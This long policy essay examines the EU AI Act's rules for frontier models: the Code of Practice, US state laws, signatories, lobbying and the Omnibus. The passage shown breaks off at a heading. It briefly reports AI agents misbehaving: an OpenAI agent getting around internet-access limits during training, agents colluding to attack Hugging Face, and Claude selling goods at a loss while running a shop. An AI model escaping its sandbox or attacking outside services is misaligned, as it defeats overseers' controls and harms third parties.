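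In the same speech, she said Europe doesn't need to develop the frontier technology to gain the most from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". The shift makes her a more credible host, because Europe would have less to gain from slowing its rivals. It also leaves her with less influence, since she would be asking foreign companies to hold back a technology that Europe has decided to buy.

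The Commission has no general power to slow AI down. Under the AI Act, it can restrict a particular model because of a particular risk, but it can't tell every developer to wait six months. The companies would have to agree to a general slowdown, and President Trump firmly opposes regulating the industry. Some American officials and executives also argue that a slowdown would give China an advantage. That objection has force against an agreement between American companies alone, but it is weaker if Chinese developers join or only the riskiest work is slowed.

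An agreement between competitors to delay their products could violate competition law, which the Commission enforces in the EU. The Commission could help the companies by explaining in advance which kinds of safety agreement it would accept. European testers could also work with those from Canada and Britain to check whether each company was keeping its promise, since its rivals would be reluctant to take its word for it. EU leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI, at their Dublin meeting in November, and plan to return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

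### Did American states copy the EU?

Siegmann and Anderljung thought it much less likely that EU rules would spread to US federal law than to individual states. They expected California to be the most receptive, since it had already adopted a data protection law similar to the GDPR. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Both laws resemble the European rules, with some important differences:

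| | EU | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; a public summary only if necessary | Public | Public |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

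The similarities don't prove that the states copied the EU. The state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, not the EU's. California's legislature also passed a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before the Code existed, although the governor vetoed it. The idea of a safety framework came from the companies, several of which had published one before any law required it, and both European and Californian lawmakers seem to have drawn on their work.

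EU rules may still have made the state laws easier to pass. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how companies that already follow EU rules have less reason to resist similar ones elsewhere, and may even lobby for them. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers that had signed the EU Code as complying with the state's requirements. California didn't adopt the proposal, but it shows that OpenAI wanted to use the same compliance work for both. Illinois lawmakers took up frontier AI bills later still, when they could borrow from California and New York as well as the EU, so European influence there is even harder to trace.

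Whatever their origin, US state laws make the EU's rules harder to escape. A developer that leaves Europe to avoid writing a safety framework still has to publish one in California. The AI Office can also compare the published framework with the one it receives and ask about any differences. California's law clearly covers internal use. A court in California also has far more practical power over a company based there than a court in Luxembourg does.

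But the state laws can't replace EU regulation. For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, a $1 million penalty is less than ten minutes' revenue, and neither law requires external evaluations like those in the Code. The state laws may also be less durable. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. American courts can't strike down the AI Act, so developers that sell in Europe would still have to comply with it.

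## Have the rules changed what developers do?

A law can affect companies before anyone enforces it. For example, a developer may test a model more thoroughly because it expects questions from the AI Office. But anything the developer would have done anyway is not an effect of the law.

The best evidence that the rules changed what a developer does would be an internal record, such as minutes showing that managers delayed a release because an assessment under the Code found the risk unacceptable, but outsiders rarely see such records. The next best evidence is a change that EU rules require and no other law or pledge does. A change that follows a deadline is weaker evidence, because other events around the same time could have caused it. A developer's statement that it complies may only describe what it was already doing.

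It is also hard to say when the rules began to have an effect, because developers could have started following the Code of Practice before it was final. Three drafts circulated before the final version of July 2025, and METR based an early edition of its template for safety frameworks on the third draft.

### Practice before the Code

The leading developers were already taking many of the measures now in the Code. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it the same year. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

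Other developers did much less. Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that several companies had not released a framework. Developers did not consistently publish model cards, which summarise a model's abilities and tests, and many of the cards they did publish left out safety tests. Even Anthropic, which had the most experience with frameworks, lacked a comprehensive plan for cyber offence.

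The Code could therefore improve safety by bringing careless developers up to the standard of careful ones, or by getting careful ones to cover more risks and accept more outside checks.

### Who signed?

On 1 August 2025, the Commission named 26 companies as the first signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The reason for the drop is unclear.

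The number of signatures is weak evidence of safety. Many signatories are small firms, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company can sign the Safety and Security chapter even if it has no plans for a model with systemic risk. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not among the signatories.

Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In July 2026, Meta did sign a different EU code (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*), which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and not dangerous capabilities.

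Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI accepted the safety chapter despite this hostility to the rest, which suggests that it did not expect the chapter to be much of a burden.

Companies also had reasons to sign that had little to do with safety. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

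### What independent ratings found

SaferAI compared 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published four months after the EU duties began to apply. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

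A framework that combined the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another. The gap between this combination and the median company was largest in governance, at 75% to 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although the Code asks signatories for such criteria. However, SaferAI rated the companies' written promises, and a company can do more or less than it promises.

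The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades on the American scale, from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A.

| Company | Code of Practice | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
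| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (by Google) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Refused | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | Not signed | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Signed | 0.33 | F |

The experts couldn't judge how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Their evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, so the index can only show how developers prepared for enforcement.

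### Do signatories do better?

The five companies that signed the safety chapter score about 1.6 on average, and the other four about 0.9. This is weak evidence that signing made any company safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already led the first edition of the index in 2024, before the Code existed, and a company that already tests its models carefully gives up little by signing. The other two signatories, xAI and Mistral, average about 0.5, less than the companies that didn't sign. Signing the Code is also one of the index's indicators, though this probably makes only a small difference to the scores.

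Changes since the December 2025 edition don't favour signatories either. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and OpenAI's grade dropped slightly. But the reviewers marked xAI down partly because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The reviewers would have marked it down for this whether or not xAI had signed.

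Even a perfect comparison of signatories and non-signatories would measure only the effect of signing, not of the law. Article 55 binds Meta as much as OpenAI if both sell models with systemic risk in the EU. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need similar developers that it doesn't cover, but almost every leading developer has users in Europe.

Mistral signed the Code and had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but the index found none and gave it an F for this. That is not necessarily a breach of the Code, because a signatory may not have to publish its framework, and Mistral has until August 2027 to make its older models comply. Outside raters can't give Mistral credit for a confidential framework, even if it has a good one. The AI Office could help by publishing anonymous comparisons of the frameworks it receives.

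### Changes that only the EU asked for

Several laws and pledges push developers in the same direction. Of the practices below, only the EU's Code requires coverage of harmful manipulation and external evaluation, so changes in these say the most about its influence:

| Practice | Who asks for it | Position in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published safety framework | Seoul commitments, California | Five of the nine companies had one |
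| Covering loss of control | EU Code, California | Meta had added it |
| Covering harmful manipulation | EU Code | OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added it, while Meta had not tested for it |
| Independent external evaluation | EU Code | Almost no company had a genuinely independent review |
| Stopping if the risk is too high | Seoul commitments, EU Code | Four companies had weakened their promises |

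The clearest sign of EU influence is how developers treat manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. In May 2026, it included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for the Code and Californian law. California's law doesn't list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so the Code is the more likely reason OpenAI brought it back. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, soon after Google signed the Code, although it said the addition came from its own research. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, tested for other dangers but not manipulation.

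Three companies are a small sample, and writing about a risk is easier than reducing it. To find out whether the Code has changed OpenAI's work, the AI Office would have to ask the company how many people now test for manipulation and whether any result has changed a release.

External evaluation shows less sign of change. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence, and that Anthropic had no independent audit. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before external testing finished. If developers had prepared early for the Code, the index should have shown an improvement in this area.

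Later improvements may be harder to attribute to the EU. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined an American plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December, several developers also accepted ten principles for responsible AI drafted by a British foundation. If a developer hires auditors in 2027, it could be responding to EU rules, the American plan or neither.

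New disclosures raise the same problem. Martino Lena points out that a developer can satisfy the Code while disclosing little, or disclose a great deal voluntarily. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, stresses that the company had tested its models, published reports on them and brought in outside experts "for years". If so, OpenAI had to change little. But companies like to present their responsible behaviour as voluntary, so this account probably understates any effect the law had.

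Some of the rules' influence may be impossible to trace. METR released its Code-based template into the public domain, so a company can copy whole passages without mentioning the EU. This could matter most for smaller developers without a policy team.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version commits the company only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises.

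Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable alternative. But the EU's duties had applied since August 2025, and Anthropic had signed a Code whose Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if the risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria.

Dropping a promise is not itself a breach. A company can have a duty to do something that it no longer promises the public. A conflict arises only if the company goes ahead with a risk it should have judged unacceptable, and that depends on where it puts the exception for competitors. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, estimates that its new model would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 3 in 10,000 a year:

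| Alder's policy | What Measure 4.2 requires |
| --- | --- |
| Accept at most 1 in 10,000 and stop above that | Alder must stop, as its policy says |
| Accept at most 1 in 10,000, but go ahead anyway if rivals do | Alder must stop, whatever its rivals do |
| Accept at most 1 in 10,000 more than the risk that rivals' models already create | Alder may proceed if most of the danger would exist without its model |

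In the second row, Alder has found the risk unacceptable but wants to proceed anyway, which the Code forbids. In the third, the exception is part of the definition of acceptable risk, so Measure 4.2 doesn't stop Alder. The AI Office would have to argue under Measure 4.1 that the criterion itself is inappropriate, which would be harder.

Anthropic's new policy is therefore compatible with the Code only if the company applies stricter criteria in Europe, or builds the comparison with competitors into its criteria and can justify doing so. Its public policy isn't enough to tell whether it meets either condition, because a developer can give the AI Office a separate framework for EU purposes. The Office should ask Anthropic what it would do if its own assessment found an unacceptable risk and a competitor had already released a similar model.

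The argument for the exception is that a developer that stops alone will fall behind its competitors. A binding rule for everybody would reduce that disadvantage, but in February 2026 the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules, and competitors could still advance outside Europe. Anthropic's change suggests that EU law had not given it enough confidence that others would stop too.

The law may even have given companies a reason to promise less. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, and the Code also holds developers largely to criteria they write themselves. A lawyer would advise such a company to make its promises vaguer. Companies' promises did weaken as the American and European rules took effect, but growing competition would explain the timing just as well.

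SaferAI adds that without a public record of what changed and why, outsiders can't tell whether a revision is sensible or weakens a developer's commitments. The Code requires developers to keep changelogs but not to publish them.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In September, it paused training of its most capable models more broadly after an agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer.

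These steps closely resemble those in Measure 4.2, which are to stop, add safeguards and assess the risk again. OpenAI's first announcement also came only 16 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. But OpenAI had discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it attributed the pauses to such incidents and the need for better safeguards. Any company in that position would have had other reasons to stop, including fear of lawsuits and of another attack.

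Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Meta never signed the Code, so the delay can't be the result of a commitment under Measure 4.2, though the wider duty in Article 55 may have played a part.

The law could still have influenced the decisions without being the main reason for them. A manager arguing for a pause could have pointed out that the AI Office would soon ask what the company had done after the attack. The Commission could investigate by requesting records of the decisions, including the options managers considered and the legal advice they received. Records showing that managers had planned a shorter pause until their lawyers raised Article 55 would be much better evidence of the law's influence than the dates.

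The pauses are also a reason not to judge developers by their written promises alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped grade the companies, told the Future of Life Institute that "they're planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The weaker promises allow this, but OpenAI stopped training and held back a flagship model after weakening its promise.

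## Why might EU lawmaking get the balance wrong?

The way the EU makes laws has caused several weaknesses in the rules, such as the unclear status of unreleased models and developers' freedom to set their own limits. It can also create duties that burden companies without reducing severe risks.

### The limits of the EU's powers

The EU can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power over dangerous technology. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The Court of Justice enforces this limit, and in 2000 it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states.

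The rules for models reflect this legal basis. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and most duties depend on placing a model on that market. The final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) puts the functioning of the internal market first among its aims, ahead of health and safety.

But Article 114 probably leaves room for much stricter rules. It requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection for health and safety, and the Court has upheld strict EU rules on tobacco products under the same article. In 2014 the Court also upheld an EU agency's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. If member states were likely to pass conflicting laws on the internal use of AI models, the EU could harmonise those laws. So the treaty helps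 explain the Act's focus on markets, but it didn't force lawmakers to leave it unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models.

EU measures must also be proportionate. According to *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), this means a measure must be suitable for its purpose and necessary, and its burden must not be excessive compared with its aim. The draft adds that measures should be stricter where the possible harm is severe, even if it is uncertain. Proportionality can therefore justify heavy duties for a few very dangerous models, but the same duties are harder to justify for a model far behind the frontier.

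National security is a firmer limit, because the treaties leave it to the member states. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that builds a hacking agent only for an intelligence service therefore doesn't have to follow the Act's rules for systems, however much damage the agent could do if stolen. The Act still covers a general-purpose model that the developer also sells to ordinary customers.

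Secrecy can limit supervision even of those models. The Code lets a developer redact its Model Report if national security law requires it. If the American government classified the results of a biological weapons test, the developer might have to withhold the most important pages from the AI Office. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen is dangerous in itself. The Code partly addresses this problem by accepting "proxy evaluations", which test a model on harmless stand-ins for classified material.

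### Rules added late

The Commission built its 2021 proposal around uses of AI, so general-purpose models did not fit naturally into it. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how lawmakers tried to include them. Late in 2022 the Council proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but left the hard questions to the Commission. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating any AI that writes complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. His objection was reasonable, because people use the same chatbot for birthday speeches and legal advice. By June Parliament had settled on separate duties for foundation models.

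Some governments thought even this went too far. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for self-regulation through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Negotiators compromised in December. The duties became binding, and the heaviest apply only to the most capable models. But most of the detail went into a voluntary code, which was close to what the three governments had wanted.

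The late start left little time to work out that detail. The duties had to apply a year after the Act entered into force. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that lawmakers chose a code because the usual procedure for writing standards takes much longer. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. In the second draft, the drafters admitted that there had been "insufficient time to produce a more detailed proposal". The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after its legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began.

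Starting late also had an advantage, because the Code's drafters could draw on safety frameworks that companies only began to write in 2023. Anyone writing rules for models in 2021 would have been working before ChatGPT was released.

### Who influenced the rules?

Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. Of senior Commission officials' 97 meetings on AI, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Large companies can afford this lobbying. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation critical of corporate power, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025.

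Meetings are evidence of access, not of influence. Position papers are more useful, because they can be compared with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests:

| What the company asked for in 2023 | What the Act says |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft: remove references to independent experts | Article 55 does not require outside testers, though the Code does |
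| Microsoft: exempt foundation models that are not placed on the market | Most duties depend on placing a model on the market |
| Google: cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | The strictest duties cover only the most capable models, whatever their use |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta: no duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Developers must publish a summary of the training content |

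The companies got part of what they wanted. Even where the law matches a request, lobbying may not be the reason. EU product law has long started from the moment a product reaches the market, so negotiators may not have needed Microsoft to persuade them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in November 2023 that the large technology companies had largely prevented the rules that foundation models needed. This conclusion was premature, because negotiators agreed on binding duties a month later.

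The companies had better access than other groups when experts drafted the Code. Developers made up only about 4% of the roughly 1,000 participants at the first meeting, but they also had their own workshops with the drafters. CSIS predicted that the real discussions would take place there. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, reports that about 350 other organisations couldn't attend these workshops. In the meetings they could attend, they had to submit questions in advance and couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, but it came after the third draft, and the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that a few leading American companies again had privileged access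 in the last weeks.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process, because they had business ties to developers. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups were taking this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised comments. This work could still have affected which comments the drafters noticed, but there is no evidence that it changed a particular measure.

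The drafters had good reason to consult developers closely, since developers know which tests are feasible. But developers also had unusual bargaining power because the Code is voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. If the leading developers had all refused, Article 55 would still have applied, but the AI Office would have had to assess a different method of compliance for each company. The drafters therefore had to consider what developers would sign as well as what would make models safer.

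### What changed between the drafts of the Code?

The second draft appeared in December 2024 and the third in March 2025. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the same experts reduced the commitments for models with systemic risk from 19 to 16, and the final text has ten. Much of this was reorganisation, so the number says little about strictness. The content changed in both directions:

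| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text | Effect on severe risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on risk | Second: a level of unacceptable risk for each danger, if possible on a scale comparable between companies | Each developer defines its own risk tiers | Weaker |
| Deciding to proceed | Third: the risk assessment "informs" the decision | The developer proceeds only if the risk is acceptable | Firmer wording |
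| External checks | Third: outside assessment of systemic risks, including model tests | Outside model tests, with two exceptions | Narrower |
| Staff who report risks | Third: a commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |
| Biological and similar risks | Second: weapons attacks | Attacks or accidents | Broader |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second: one of five risks that every developer must assess | One of many examples to consider | Little change |

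The loss of the comparable scale probably matters most. The scale would have made it easier for the AI Office to object when one developer tolerated far more dangerous capabilities than another. The drafters had qualified the idea with "where possible", so companies might have avoided it anyway, but the final text omits even this qualified version.

The commitment against retaliation would have mattered most to employees outside Europe, for whom the EU's whistleblower directive does little.

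Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the final version made external testing mandatory after discussions about removing the requirement.

On security, the final text kept the third draft's minimum but removed the explicit path to stronger protection. The third draft required at least "SL3", a security level defined by the American research organisation RAND, and named two higher levels that developers should reach later. The final text lets each developer set its own goal, but the attackers that developers must at least protect against closely match those RAND used to define SL3.

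The second draft also had performance indicators, which the drafters later dropped. Some would have been easy to satisfy. One measured the percentage of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A developer could have met that target even with badly chosen levels.

The best evidence that lobbying changed the text concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for discrimination to become an optional risk, and in the third draft it did. But there was also a legal argument for the change, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The change may have been bad for fundamental rights, but it probably had little effect on the risk of a pandemic or a major cyberattack.

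### One law with many aims

Copyright caused the fiercest arguments over the Code. A member of a non-profit group told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft dropped a duty to carry out copyright checks on datasets from other companies and instead required reasonable efforts to obtain information. Authors may have lost important protection, but the change had no obvious effect on severe risks. Arguing over copyright took up time that drafters and companies could have spent on safety margins.

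The Code's extra subjects go beyond copyright. When developers look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, the Code directs them to consider examples such as the environment, economic security and animal welfare. Concern about competitiveness, by contrast, creates pressure to demand less of developers. In February 2025, while the experts were still deciding what safety required, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

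The Act's breadth can also help safety. A law only about biological weapons and loss of control might have interested few members of Parliament in 2023, whereas creators' organisations, consumer groups and civil rights campaigners all had reasons to support regulating large models. The Code also keeps copyright in a separate chapter, so xAI could sign the safety chapter alone. The more serious problem is that safety has to compete with other issues for the AI Office's time. In the Office's first formal requests, about twice as many companies received questions about copyright and training data as about safety.

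### Late standards and the Omnibus

The high-risk rules depend on harmonised standards for their technical detail. CSIS reported in late 2024 that the European standards bodies aimed to finish these standards by April 2025, well over a year before the rules were due to apply. The bodies missed that date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Omnibus, citing the missing standards as a main reason for delaying the rules.

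Parliament and the Council themselves nearly ran out of time to postpone the Act's high-risk rules. Koever (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that their talks broke down in late April 2026 over how the Act should treat products that other EU safety laws already cover. They reached a deal in May, and members of Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's announcement. The Council approved it on 29 June, 34 days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The deal postponed those rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI in products such as medical devices.

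The delay has little direct effect on the most capable models. The Omnibus left their developers' duties in place, and developers could follow the Code instead of waiting for a standard. The improvised Code thus proved more durable than the standards that EU product law usually relies on. But the delay does have an indirect effect, because the postponed rules include those for AI in critical infrastructure, such as duties on human oversight. If an electricity company gives an AI agent control of part of its network in 2027, the model's developer will have duties under Article 55, but the high-risk rules for the agent itself may not yet apply.

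Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl see the Omnibus mainly as a product of lobbying by large technology companies and their associations. Those companies did lobby for simpler rules, but the lack of standards was a real problem for much smaller firms too. If the leading AI developers had controlled the outcome, they would presumably have asked for relief from the model duties, which affect them most.

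Koever also describes a clause that apparently lets the Commission remove further AI systems from the Act's scope without a new law. The European consumer organisation BEUC calls it a back door for deregulation. The Commission might use the clause sensibly, to avoid applying two sets of safety rules to the same machine. But a company that dislikes the Act would only have to persuade the Commission, not a majority in Parliament and among the member states.

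Although the Omnibus loosened some rules, it also banned AI applications that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers were responding quickly to a visible harm, since users of the chatbot Grok had made millions of such images within a few days. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, after the final votes, so lawmakers couldn't use the Omnibus to clarify the rules on testing.

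### A product law for AI agents

EU product safety law works well for products like toasters. The manufacturer is known and tests the toaster before sale, and the toaster doesn't change afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act makes similar assumptions, and that these don't hold for AI agents.

In one example, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and offered to deliver goods in person. A later version did better in the same office, but it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console when The Wall Street Journal tried it.

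The losses were trivial, but the pattern is a problem for regulators. Claude's behaviour depended on the people it dealt with, the tools it had and earlier events, so a test before release could have covered only a small part of that behaviour. Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third gives it a bank account. Each company may have information the others need. The Act classifies systems by their intended use, so an agent meant for general office work may not count as high-risk.

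Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent chooses correctly in 99.9% of its steps and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a 1,000-step task. Most mistakes will be harmless, and a good agent can correct some of them, but a regulator who reads "99.9% accurate" could easily think the agent safer than it is. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that the Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy, suit agents poorly.

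Their criticism applies more to the Act's rules for systems than to those for the most capable models. The Code tells developers to take account of the software and tools around a model. They must update the Model Report if new tools materially change what the model can do, and must monitor the model in any agents they run themselves. The list of risk sources also includes "colluding" with other AI systems, which some of OpenAI's agents did a year later when they attacked Hugging Face together. But the Code lacks detailed guidance on preventing collusion. The drafters foresaw this gap and wrote in the second and third drafts that models used in agents might need additional measures.

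### Can the EU correct its mistakes?

A law about a fast-moving technology will contain errors, so it matters how quickly lawmakers can repair them. The Act offers several ways to do this, with different amounts of political agreement:

| Method | Who has to agree | Use so far for the model rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Published in July 2025, but they leave much of the position of unreleased models open |
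| Delegated act, for instance to change the computing threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No public sign of one by late October 2026 |
| Revision of the Code | Experts and the AI Office, then each signatory | The Commission still presented the July 2025 text in September 2026 |
| Harmonised standard | Standards bodies and the Commission | None yet |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the Council | The Omnibus, which widened the AI Office's supervision but left the developers' duties unchanged |

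So the EU has already used the most demanding method, mainly to give companies more time, but hasn't yet used some of the easier ones to update the rules for the most capable models. Waiting may be reasonable, since the Commission got its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and it makes sense to learn from the first Model Reports before rewriting the Code. But the leading models changed greatly in the year after July 2025, and the Commission knew about the problems with the threshold before the model duties began to apply.

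Harmonised standards could weaken the rules as well as improve them. CSIS notes that industry experts outnumber representatives of civil society and trade unions in the bodies that write the standards, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this could dilute the limits on AI agents. A weak standard would also do more damage than a weak code of practice, because companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law.

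Revising the Code is the most promising way to add measures for agents or restore a comparable scale of risk, since it needs no new legislation. One large drawback is that signatories would have to sign any update themselves, according to the third draft's preamble. A developer could refuse the new version and keep following the old one, and would lose little unless the Commission stopped accepting the old text as evidence of compliance.

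## How could weak rules harm safety?

A rule that requires little of developers makes people less safe if their response to it adds more risk than the rule removes. They may trust AI too much, do less for safety than before or stop asking for better rules. A weak rule can also give the least careful companies an advantage.

### False reassurance

If a rule makes companies more confident that a model is safe, they may use it more, and the extra use can cancel out a weak rule much more easily than a strong one. Suppose a rule cuts the risk of serious harm from each use by 10%, but companies then use the model 20% more. Total risk rises by 8%, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. In general, if a rule cuts the risk per use by a share *r*, total risk rises once use grows by more than *r*/(1 − *r*). That threshold is about 11% for a 10% cut and 100% for a 50% cut.

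More use also brings benefits, and people may willingly accept 8% more risk to get them. It's a problem if they think the rule has halved the risk and would have chosen differently had they known the true figure.

Evidence is mixed on whether official-looking labels raise trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of such an increase. One possible explanation is that labels mostly affect opinions of moderately trustworthy systems. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) notes that seals on shopping websites raised customers' trust.

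Weak rules could lead governments and large organisations to relax. A health ministry that thinks the Commission has dealt with AI-assisted pandemics, for example, may spend less on preparing for one. This is a greater danger than people using a model more because of its label. Labels matter less for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, only on high-risk systems, and compliance with Article 55 won't lead a terrorist to use a model more.

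*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) explains why AI test results can give people too much confidence. Engineers understand what causes damage in a car crash, so they can expect a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h to protect them at lower speeds too. Nobody understands AI models that well, so a good score on one set of questions guarantees little about how a model will do on another. A law that relies on such scores can leave people more confident than the evidence justifies.

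### The minimum becomes the maximum

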